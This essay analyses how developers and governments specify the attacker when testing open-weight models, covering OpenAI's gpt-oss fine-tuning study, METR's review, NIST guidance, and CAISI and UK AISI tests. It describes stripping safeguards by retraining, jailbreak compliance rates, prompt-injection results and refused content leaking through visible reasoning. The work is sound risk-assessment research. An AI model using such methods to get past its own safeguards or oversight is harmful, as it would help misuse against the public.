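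OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed all of this and concluded that the retrained gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before it ran the final experiments. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit, removing a comparison between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

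The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a retrained o4-mini. They also questioned the researchers for an hour. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR therefore reviewed the method and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

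METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In one of those six, METR asked OpenAI to clarify what computing power, machine-learning expertise and access to data it assumed "low-resource actors" would have. METR cites the paper's description of the adversary as OpenAI's answer. So outside reviewers prompted at least some of the precision in the best-known attacker specification for open weights.

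METR asked about low-resource actors, but the attacker in the published description has a seven-figure computing budget. The two are consistent only if "low-resource" means poor compared with a leading AI company. Nobody has separately described an attacker with, say, $5,000, even though the biology results suggest that such a person might get much of the benefit.

Four of the urgent recommendations concerned elicitation, including the one about the threat model. OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA, reported how often the model refused before and after retraining, and showed how results on one evaluation changed with more computing per question. In response to another urgent recommendation, it fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of ProtocolQA and reran all the models.

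METR cared about ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model's rating could therefore depend on this one test. A reviewer had recommended dropping it because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap. Keeping the test seems reasonable, particularly since the newer TroubleshootingBench supported the same conclusion, but relying on it shows how little separated a pass from a fail.

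METR's main remaining doubt was about how OpenAI decides whether to rate a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed and the other five urgent ones as implemented. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 17 recommendations overall, but METR's own count is eight.

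Outsiders therefore know fairly well which attacker OpenAI simulated, but not what that attacker would have had to achieve for OpenAI to withhold the weights.

### How bad was the "worst case"?

The paper's title refers to "worst-case" risks, but the researchers acknowledge in the text that they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their training dataset was fairly small, they used simple supporting software, and the hacking challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software. In the card, OpenAI describes the cyber scores as likely lower bounds.

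METR identified a stronger attacker that OpenAI had placed out of scope. A biology start-up with more money than the adversary OpenAI assumed might retrain the model heavily for its own work and then publish the result, without intending any harm. A novice could then benefit from the expensive training without paying for it. Wallace and colleagues do allow for retraining without malice, but not on this scale.

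The assumed upper limit also excludes a state that could train its own model, which is easier to defend on grounds of marginal risk.

Another attacker would send questions to a better closed model and use gpt-oss only for those the closed model refuses. A reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate the two models' combined score. OpenAI declined because closed models seldom refuse the mostly harmless questions in these tests, so the score would be weak evidence about real attacks. OpenAI is probably right about the tests, but the attack is still cheap and requires no machine-learning skill.

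On balance, "worst case" is a fair label for what a well-funded group outside the leading AI companies could have done with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's training system probably made up for some of the missing data. The label becomes less accurate over time because the weights stay the same while attackers get better methods and more helpful models. The researchers tried training gpt-oss on hacking solutions produced by a precursor of o3, without success, but an attacker today could use solutions from a much stronger model.

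The comparison models are now outdated. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Amazon reports 77.9 percent for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and 75.2 percent for Anthropic's closed Fable 5.2. DeepSWE doesn't test hacking, but Wallace and colleagues blamed most of gpt-oss's cyber failures on general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Models that can finish long engineering tasks have presumably overcome much of this. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a current open-weight model from the zeros on the simulated networks.

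Open models have also improved at biology. Meta's August 2026 model card for Muse Glimmer, reposted as Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, includes scores on a virology troubleshooting test. Kimi K3 scores 48.0 percent, and three models with about 30 billion parameters score between 33.7 and 43.5 percent. Wallace and colleagues give the average expert score on the original version of that test as 22 percent. Meta may have used a different version, so the comparison is only approximate.

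The newer models make gpt-oss less of a worry, since an attacker would now choose a better model. They also make a purely relative test easier to pass. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical even if no single developer took a large step, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Meta's open releases

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. They found no such tests in the technical reports for most of the others, and worried that without a common standard, developers might game their evaluations with superficial safeguards.

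Meta's preparedness report for Code World Model, an open-weight coding model released later in 2025, left out malicious fine-tuning because Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This specifies the attacker explicitly, which most releases do not do. But it describes only the end user and leaves out the expert who might retrain the model for them.

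Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is small enough to run on a good home computer. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger, closed Muse Spark. According to Meta's card, Muse Glimmer falls outside the definition of "Frontier AI" in the company's framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's promise to train a model in dangerous fields before an open release therefore did not apply. The company assessed Muse Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it at moderate risk or lower.

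The card doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning or specify an attacker's skill or budget. It comes closest when it mentions tests of the bottlenecks that would otherwise stop "real-world threat actors", but it doesn't describe those actors. The methods are in the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which Meta wrote to support its decision to deploy the closed model.

Meta justified releasing Muse Glimmer mainly on the grounds of marginal risk. The model scored about as well in biology as others of its size and below Kimi K3 on all six tests in the card, so Meta thought it unlikely to enable new threats. That is plausible for a model with about one percent of Kimi K3's parameters. On ProtocolQA, however, Muse Glimmer scored 80.2 percent, only 1.7 points below Kimi K3, and beat both models of its size. (Meta's scores are not comparable with OpenAI's, which come from a harder version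 without multiple-choice answers.) The rating of gpt-oss had depended largely on its skill with protocol errors, so it would have been worth trying further training on that skill with Muse Glimmer.

The cyber rating has even weaker support. Meta inferred it because Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same rating. But Muse Spark 1.0 was a closed model that outsiders could not retrain, and Meta's framework doesn't require the training for closed releases that it requires for open ones. The Muse Spark 1.0 rating is therefore limited evidence about Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that outsiders can retrain.

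Meta's larger release is a better test of its framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that, on the day Muse Glimmer came out, Meta announced plans to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Muse Spark 1.2 is much more capable than Muse Glimmer, scoring 57 on a general index compared with 35 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

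Meta then released the weights under a new name on October 15, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta says it can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for fine-tuning the model, including with reinforcement learning. The attacker in OpenAI's 2025 test needed their own "strong RL infrastructure." An attacker fine-tuning Muse Spark Open could download part of that infrastructure for free from the day of release, but would still have to pay for computing.

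Under its framework, Meta should have trained this model in dangerous fields while it was considering the release. Its earlier reports on the Muse Spark family can't show whether it did, because they were written for closed releases. The first release was in the Meta AI assistant, and the second, covered in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, was through an API for outside developers.

### OpenAI, Amazon and the Chinese developers

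In October 2025, OpenAI released another open-weight model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a written policy, for example to help a website moderate posts. Its technical report links to the original fine-tuning study. Relying on that study would be defensible here, because training a model to apply content policies is unlikely to teach it much virology. It would be harder to defend for a model with new scientific or hacking skills.

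Amazon's Ergo has such skills to some degree. Amazon published benchmark results with it for coding, science and office work, but these measure what the model does for an honest customer, so they don't show what a malicious modifier could do. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Amazon describes using "maximal capability assessments" to decide whether its Nova models have reached a dangerous level. The phrase doesn't mention retraining or a budget, and Amazon was describing Nova, not Ergo. "Maximal" could mean the most that the released version can do with good prompting. Testing an open-weight model only that way would repeat the mistake that OpenAI's study was meant to correct.

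Evidence about the Chinese developers is thinner. The survey by Casper and colleagues mainly covers models from 2025, so it can't show whether Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or the makers of GLM ran a fine-tuning test on their 2026 models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 and wrote that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". That doesn't rule out internal studies, and Ubicloud has a commercial interest in the subject.

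Ubicloud's results suggest that developers could easily overlook an attacker who only reads the model's reasoning. A model sometimes refused in its final answer after writing the forbidden material in its reasoning. A standard benchmark that marks only the final answer would count this as safe. A company that hosts a closed model can hide the reasoning from customers, but anyone running an open-weight model can read it without fine-tuning, training data or any budget beyond the cost of running the model.

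## The attacker in government testing guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published probably the most detailed official advice on describing an attacker. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is a set of voluntary guidelines on the deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released the first draft in July 2024. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented before the second draft came out in January 2025. The second draft is still the latest version. In early December 2026, NIST listed it alongside newer drafts on related subjects and had not published a final text.

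### Threat profiles

NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks leading to the harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. One capability may need several profiles. A criminal organisation and a nation state, for example, would use automated discovery of software flaws differently. NIST also asks developers to record how they chose the profiles, why they think the list covers enough, and how they plan to update it.

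The main text doesn't ask for the attacker's budget or deadline, so a developer could write "criminals" and move on. Two appendices provide more detail. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST separates states from non-state actors and offers three illustrative non-state profiles:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to laboratories
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant field
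- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources

NIST suggests assessing each actor's scientific experience, available time, access to materials, and ability to obtain and use AI models. This last ability includes building tools, stealing weights, fine-tuning on private data, and getting around safeguards.

These profiles would improve on "novice" or "determined actor" because they describe several kinds of resource. But they don't quantify "some funding" or "limited expertise", and they assume that the end user is also the person who modifies the model. A lone actor with little expertise would rate poorly at fine-tuning but could still download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed, so a profile for open weights needs a separate entry for what the end user can get from other people.

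NIST also advises that detailed profiles for chemical and biological weapons are mainly necessary when a model may advance the capabilities "available to malicious actors". Otherwise, a developer can usually rely on simpler methods, such as comparing its model with one that people already use. A developer of open weights should read this exemption narrowly. An open model weaker than the best closed models may still add to what attackers can do, because closed models come with monitoring and refusals that attackers have to get past.

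For cyberattacks, NIST groups attackers by motive, separating states from financially motivated criminals, and by sophistication, separating those who use previously unknown flaws from those who rely on ready-made tools. The cyber appendix also covers the number of attempts, which most company frameworks leave out, and distinguishes targets that allow many tries from closely monitored ones. NIST suggests testers document or control their costs to approximate what the attacker would be willing to pay.

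NIST expects government agencies to supply some of the chemical and biological profiles, since they know more about real threats. It suggests that developers may want to publish only broad categories of actor and share the details with a limited group. It is sensible to keep the steps of making a weapon secret, but there is much less reason to withhold that a simulated group had $500,000 for retraining. If a developer withheld both, outsiders could not judge the test.

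### Matching the attacker's resources

NIST advises testers to get the best performance they can from a model through better prompts and supporting software, fine-tuning, "or other means". If an attacker could put in more effort or resources than the testers did, the developer should account for the gap when interpreting the results.

If a developer spends $20,000 on retraining but its threat profile describes a group that could spend $500,000, the developer should treat the resulting score as a lower estimate of what the group could achieve. NIST provides no formula for adjusting the score. In the cyber appendix, it suggests forming "evidence-based hypotheses" about how much performance might improve after release, and acknowledges that better ways to estimate this are still needed.

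NIST gives more practical advice on red teams, which attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. It asks developers to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant attacker. If the team falls short, the developer can give it more resources or deeper access to the model, or divide the task into easier pieces. For example, a team with two weeks to imitate a six-month attack might start with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. NIST also asks developers to record the team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. A reader could use that record to compare the simulated attacker with the one in the developer's threat profile.

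The EU Code requires testers to match the relevant attackers, while NIST lets them fall short of this and correct for the difference. NIST's approach is more realistic for a small developer, and NIST points out that simulating an attacker accurately may also be dangerous or unethical. But testers can't correct for a gap of unknown size, so this approach works only if the threat profile includes the attacker's resources.

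In uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model, NIST advises matching participants' expertise to the threat profile and verifying that expertise with a preliminary test instead of relying on self-reports. Participants should have as much time as the attacker would. If researchers compress weeks of work into hours, they should make the task smaller. They can also test teams of two or three people, and should pay attention to unusually successful participants, who may represent a serious risk even when the average improvement is modest.

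NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it expects in the real world, partly because attackers may have more time, resources and knowledge than the red team had. It recommends a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks but, like the EU Code, gives no figure.

### Advice for models with public weights

NIST updated the second draft to be more useful to developers of open models, but it didn't write them a separate testing procedure, and the relevant advice is scattered. NIST advises red teams to consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to "direct access to the code and parameters that define the model", which attackers always have when the weights are open.

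The guidelines list fine-tuning as one of several ways to raise performance and don't require it even for open release. A developer could claim to follow them after working only on prompts and software, though the claim would be weak because they also recommend matching the attacker's access. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks are clearer, since they tie extra training to the release of weights.

The biology appendix also reverts at one point to treating the model as closed. It warns that filtering dangerous material out of the training data may fail if a malicious actor steals the weights and fine-tunes the model on the missing material. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it the same way.

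NIST advises developers to consider offering a model through an online service before publishing its weights, because options to withdraw the model after publication are "severely limited". It also advises them to consider training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and to work with hosting sites to deal with copies meant for misuse.

A developer would learn from a period of online service how customers prompt the model and what they try to do with it, but would learn much less about what outsiders could add by retraining it. A developer that used this period as evidence for an open release would therefore still need to run its own fine-tuning tests.

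### Marginal risk and the change in US policy

The marginal-risk approach in US policy on open weights goes back to a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NIST cites that report when limiting its own guidelines to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". NIST tells developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, including other models.

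An example in the cyber appendix shows how the calculation might work. If a model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of an attacker's time, each operation takes 80 percent as long as before, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks in the same period. If the harm grows in proportion, the model increases the existing risk by 25 percent. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, because faster attacks may attract more attackers.

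The result depends heavily on what the attacker already has. Suppose an older open-weight model had already automated 15 percent of the attacker's work. The new model would then cut the remaining work from 85 to 80 percent of the original, and the number of attacks would rise by only about 6 percent. An attacker who had never used the older model would still see the full 25 percent increase. A marginal-risk estimate therefore needs a description of the attacker's current tools as well as their skill and money.

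NIST wrote the guidelines under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The government has since renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST. CAISSI runs unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

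The voluntary pre-release review that Trump ordered in June 2026, under Executive Order 14409, is less transparent. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that national security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't publicly define. The government then asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to selected partners.

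If the benchmark assumes a particular attacker, the public can't see who it is, and outside developers can't use the same assumption in their own tests. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres could at least check whether the assumed attacker was realistic without publishing the details.

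In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about uplift until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses for much of its AI work.) The final version would be a good place to specify how skilled the participants in uplift studies should be. Another draft from the same month, NIST (2026), classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it concentrates on people who attack AI agents, such as by tricking somebody else's assistant, rather than on people who use a model to harm others.

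### How CAISI tested DeepSeek and Kimi

The US evaluations of Chinese open-weight models predate CAISI's latest name change, so they carry its old name. The table shows each model's condition during testing, with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute joined CAISI for the Kimi K3 test.

| Model | Condition during the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (tested September 2025) | Unmodified weights, run locally; some tests with public jailbreaks | 95–100% compliance with harmful requests under jailbreaks, against 5–12% for US models |
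| DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) | Developer's recommended settings | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 (released June 2026) | Safeguards tested with prompt-based jailbreaks | Helped develop cyber exploits; blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models |
| Kimi K3 (tested July 2026) | The developer's hosted version, before the weights came out | 32% on a test of exploit development, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |

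The testers had not retrained any of the models that produced these results. An earlier evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, ranked that model as the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time of the model's release in November 2025. That ranking also gives little indication of what an attacker could turn the model into by modifying it.

The jailbreak figures for the 2025 DeepSeek models come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. They apply to an attacker who copies a known trick from the internet and needs no budget or training in machine learning. The difference between the DeepSeek and US models is large for that attacker, but it matters much less for one who can retrain a model. OpenAI's own testers had already brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss, one of the US models in the evaluation, close to zero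 by retraining it.

Another widely reported result concerns a different kind of attacker, one who targets the model's user by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the user's AI agent reads. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The finding is useful to a company choosing an assistant, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the model is more useful to a criminal who runs it deliberately.

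NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limited DeepSeek V4 Pro to one million weighted tokens on a set of hacking challenges. A token is a short piece of text, and the weighting adjusts how much different tokens count towards the total. The limit restricts the model's resources, but CAISI did not present it as an attacker's budget. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but a criminal running the model on their own machines could let it work for longer.

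NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. It leaves out how much the attack would cost and what the attacker could gain from further training.

The Kimi K3 test came closer to measuring capability without safeguards. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers disabled the system-level safeguards of the US closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals probably explain little of the difference in scores. On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

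The estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability is fairly uncertain because it relied on that single set of exploit tests. It also can't show how the model would score after further training on hacking. OpenAI's attempts to train gpt-oss for cyberattacks improved it very little, but that result may not carry over to Kimi K3, which is a much more capable model to start from.

Testing unmodified models is a reasonable way to compare American and Chinese progress, which is part of CAISI's job, but it is a poor basis for judging the risk of an open release. CAISI's predecessor recommended fine-tuning in its guidelines, so a fine-tuned version would be a natural addition to the next evaluation. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the testers already had the weights and the computers to run them.

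### British research on removing safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute has addressed retraining more directly in its research. In a post on managing the risks of open weights, the institute writes that people can remove a model's safeguards "quickly and cheaply". It also uses the post to introduce a joint study with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

That study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), tested whether removing dangerous biology from a model's data before training makes the model harder to misuse. The researchers trained models with about seven billion parameters on filtered data, then attacked them by fine-tuning on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

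These numbers specify the modifier's effort more exactly than anything in NIST's guidelines, but a reader would still need to work out who could collect 300 million tokens of suitable text. Collecting that text is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore helps most against a novice who doesn't know what to look for, and less against a specialist who already has the right papers.

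### Chinese and international documents

China has an official framework and a separate one from researchers. The official one, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is guidance, not law. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2025 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This identifies the attacker's motive but doesn't specify their skill or money.

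Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework has no official force. Assessors using it analyse each risk by its deployment environment, its "threat source" and the capability that enables it. The attacker is therefore a standard part of the analysis, much as in NIST's threat profiles, and assessors could naturally record whether the weights are public under the deployment environment.

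Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. At a meeting in December 2025, members of the international network of government AI institutes discussed a narrower topic, good practice for automated evaluations, and NIST describes the result as a preliminary consensus.

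### Who is named, and who is bound

NIST's guidelines specify the attacker most clearly, with several profiles for biology and a set of categories for cyberattacks. China's official framework refers to broad groups such as terrorists. The EU Code requires developers to consider "relevant misuse actors" but lets them choose which ones. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 describes an attacker's skill.

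None of these documents states how much money, how many people or how many months a misuse actor has. The tests provide the nearest figures, such as CAISI's limit of one million weighted tokens and the 300 million tokens in the British study. Researchers chose both numbers to make an experiment work, so a developer shouldn't use them as estimates of a typical criminal's resources.

NIST recommends fine-tuning as one of several methods. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation and includes fine-tuning among its examples, which makes it hard to justify testing an open model without changing its weights. But neither document sets a minimum amount of retraining.

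The documents that bind developers describe the attacker in the least detail. The AI Act is law, while the Code commits only the companies that signed it. NIST can issue guidelines but cannot make them binding, according to Just Security. NIST's guidelines might still gain some influence in Europe, because a regulator could cite them as evidence of the "state of the art" that Article 55 requires. A developer could fairly reply that NIST has left the guidelines in draft for almost two years, and that CAISI's published tests of Chinese open-weight models did not include the fine-tuning the guidelines recommend.

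## How the choice of attacker changes a test's verdict

Suppose a developer wants to publish a new model's weights and has tested how much the model could help with biological weapons. The numbers here are invented. The model scores 30 on the hazard test as released, 38 after a week of cheap fine-tuning, and 52 after specialists spend $1 million on further training. The developer's framework rules out an open release at 45 or above.

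All three scores are accurate, and the developer has to decide which one counts.

### One model, two verdicts

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" rules out the score of 30 but can support either of the other two. The model passes at 38 if the developer treats the $1 million group as speculative, but fails at 52 if a regulator treats that group as foreseeable.

Under the EU Code, the developer's own risk scenario determines the "relevant misuse actors". A scenario about a lone amateur gives a result of 38, or 30 on the most literal reading, and one about a well-funded group gives 52. The model would fail even at 38 if the safety margin were wide enough, but the developer also sets the margin.

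The term "determined actor" can support all three scores because it equally describes a group that raises $1 million, a hobbyist who spends a week retraining the model, and someone who types prompts into the released version every evening for a month.

The wording matters this much only because the scores fall on both sides of the limit. Leaving margins aside, every reading would allow release if the $1 million attack had reached only 41, and none would if the model had scored 47 as released. Real cases come close to the limit, as gpt-oss did when OpenAI judged it against a model that was itself near the High threshold.

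### The baseline needs the same attacker

The developer may argue that the release adds little because people can already download a similar model. Suppose an older open model gets the same three treatments.

| Treatment (invented scores) | New model | Older model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| A week of cheap fine-tuning | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| $1 million of work by specialists | 52 | 50 | 2 |

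If testers train only the new model for harm and compare it with the older one as released, the added risk appears to be 52 − 29 = 23 points. If they train both, it is 52 − 50 = 2 points. Nearly all of the 23 points came from the work of specialists, whom an attacker could have paid to train the older model instead. Unequal training can also favour the developer. Comparing the new model after cheap fine-tuning with the older one after full training by specialists gives 38 − 50 = −12 points, which makes the new model look safer.

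OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models had the first kind of mismatch. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more even comparison for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection rates a model by how much risk it adds beyond what comparable open models already pose. In biology, it compared Beam with 12 others, each at its recommended settings and highest reasoning effort. Testing at recommended settings treats the models alike, but it can't show whether one would gain more than the others from harmful retraining.

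That kind of difference may appear only under a strong attacker. If the older model's developer had filtered biology out of its training data, the $1 million group of specialists might have raised the model's score only to 40. The gap would then be 12 points for that group and still one point for the hobbyist. Testers therefore have to choose an attacker for a marginal-risk comparison too, and use the same one for both models.

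Even the correct difference of 2 points doesn't settle whether to publish. Both models score above 45 after the full treatment, so the release fails a fixed threshold but would probably pass a purely marginal test.

### Patience is also an assumption

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5 percent, that chance is about 23 percent for five attempts and about 99 percent for a hundred. With the same model and the same attacker skill, a tester who allows five attempts will report that the attacker probably fails, while one who allows a hundred will report near-certain success.

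Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 5 percent might mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19, so a hundred tries would solve no more tasks than one try. Testers can check for this by recording results for each task.

The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. A hacker attacking a private copy of a program usually knows at once whether the attack succeeded. A novice with a hundred different laboratory protocols may need weeks to test one of them, so having a hundred tries helps the novice much less.

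In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI let models submit answers repeatedly and, in some runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback made no significant difference on three of the five benchmarks they compared. A specification that gives only a number of attempts therefore omits whether the attacker gets feedback, which can greatly affect the result.

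### What a larger budget buys

An attacker can also let each attempt run longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled.

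AISI's *More compute, more capability* relates such budgets to the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. If a framework set its limit at tasks that take an expert a full working day, the same model would pass with the small budget and fail with the large one.

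McFadyen and colleagues suggest that high budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers and low budgets about poorer ones. That is right in principle, but the sums in these tests are small. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit averaged about $10 each and never cost more than $60. A hundred of them would cost about $1,000, which many teenagers could raise. A tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens is therefore simulating an attacker who gives up early rather than one who lacks money.

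An attacker's budget matters more for longer tasks. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week needs billions of tokens. At the same price per token, a hundred attempts at two billion tokens each would cost at least $40,000.

A larger computing budget doesn't always help. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled an already large budget on a software engineering test and gained only 0.3 percentage points. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the hacking tasks it failed, yet doubling its limit to five million made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a budget can change a score, but all 12 models they studied were closed, so the results don't show how much it would change a particular open model's score. Testers have to raise that model's budget and see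 whether its score keeps rising.

### Which novice, with what help

Assumptions about people are harder to vary than token limits, but several studies published in 2026 suggest that they matter too.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. They worked without human guidance on tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So few people finished the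 core steps that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices only computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI access raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16. The groups were small, with ten people without a scientific background answering the written questions and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience doing the coding tasks.

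Both teams used leading closed models from mid-2025, so the models probably explain little of the difference. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. If so, a novice with a partner skilled in laboratory work could be considerably more dangerous than a novice alone, and testers would need to specify the size of the group as well as its members' knowledge.

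The attacker's resources may have affected the result of one task in the computer study. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave everyone attempting a virology design problem the published paper that described the underlying method. The AI group scored 53.4 percent and the others 58.2 percent, statistically about the same. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed much of the work AI would have helped with. Participants were also missing part of the instructions for this task, so the result is only suggestive.

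Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) described their attacker in more detail in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans with or without an unreleased model. For biology, each had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. They planned as a lone attacker with $7,500, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers found material uplift for radiological weapons but none for biological, chemical or nuclear ones.

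Amazon then trained the model against the radiological misuse and updated its content moderation, and the model fell below the thresholds on a retest. An open-weight developer couldn't rely on either measure after release.

A company could cite any of these three studies as evidence about "novices". Amazon's participants would probably meet OpenAI's definition, which requires a basic relevant technical background, but the English and philosophy graduates in the computer study probably wouldn't.

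The studies also used different tasks and scoring, so the difference in participants may not explain the whole gap in their results. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so an effect of experience would have been hard to detect.

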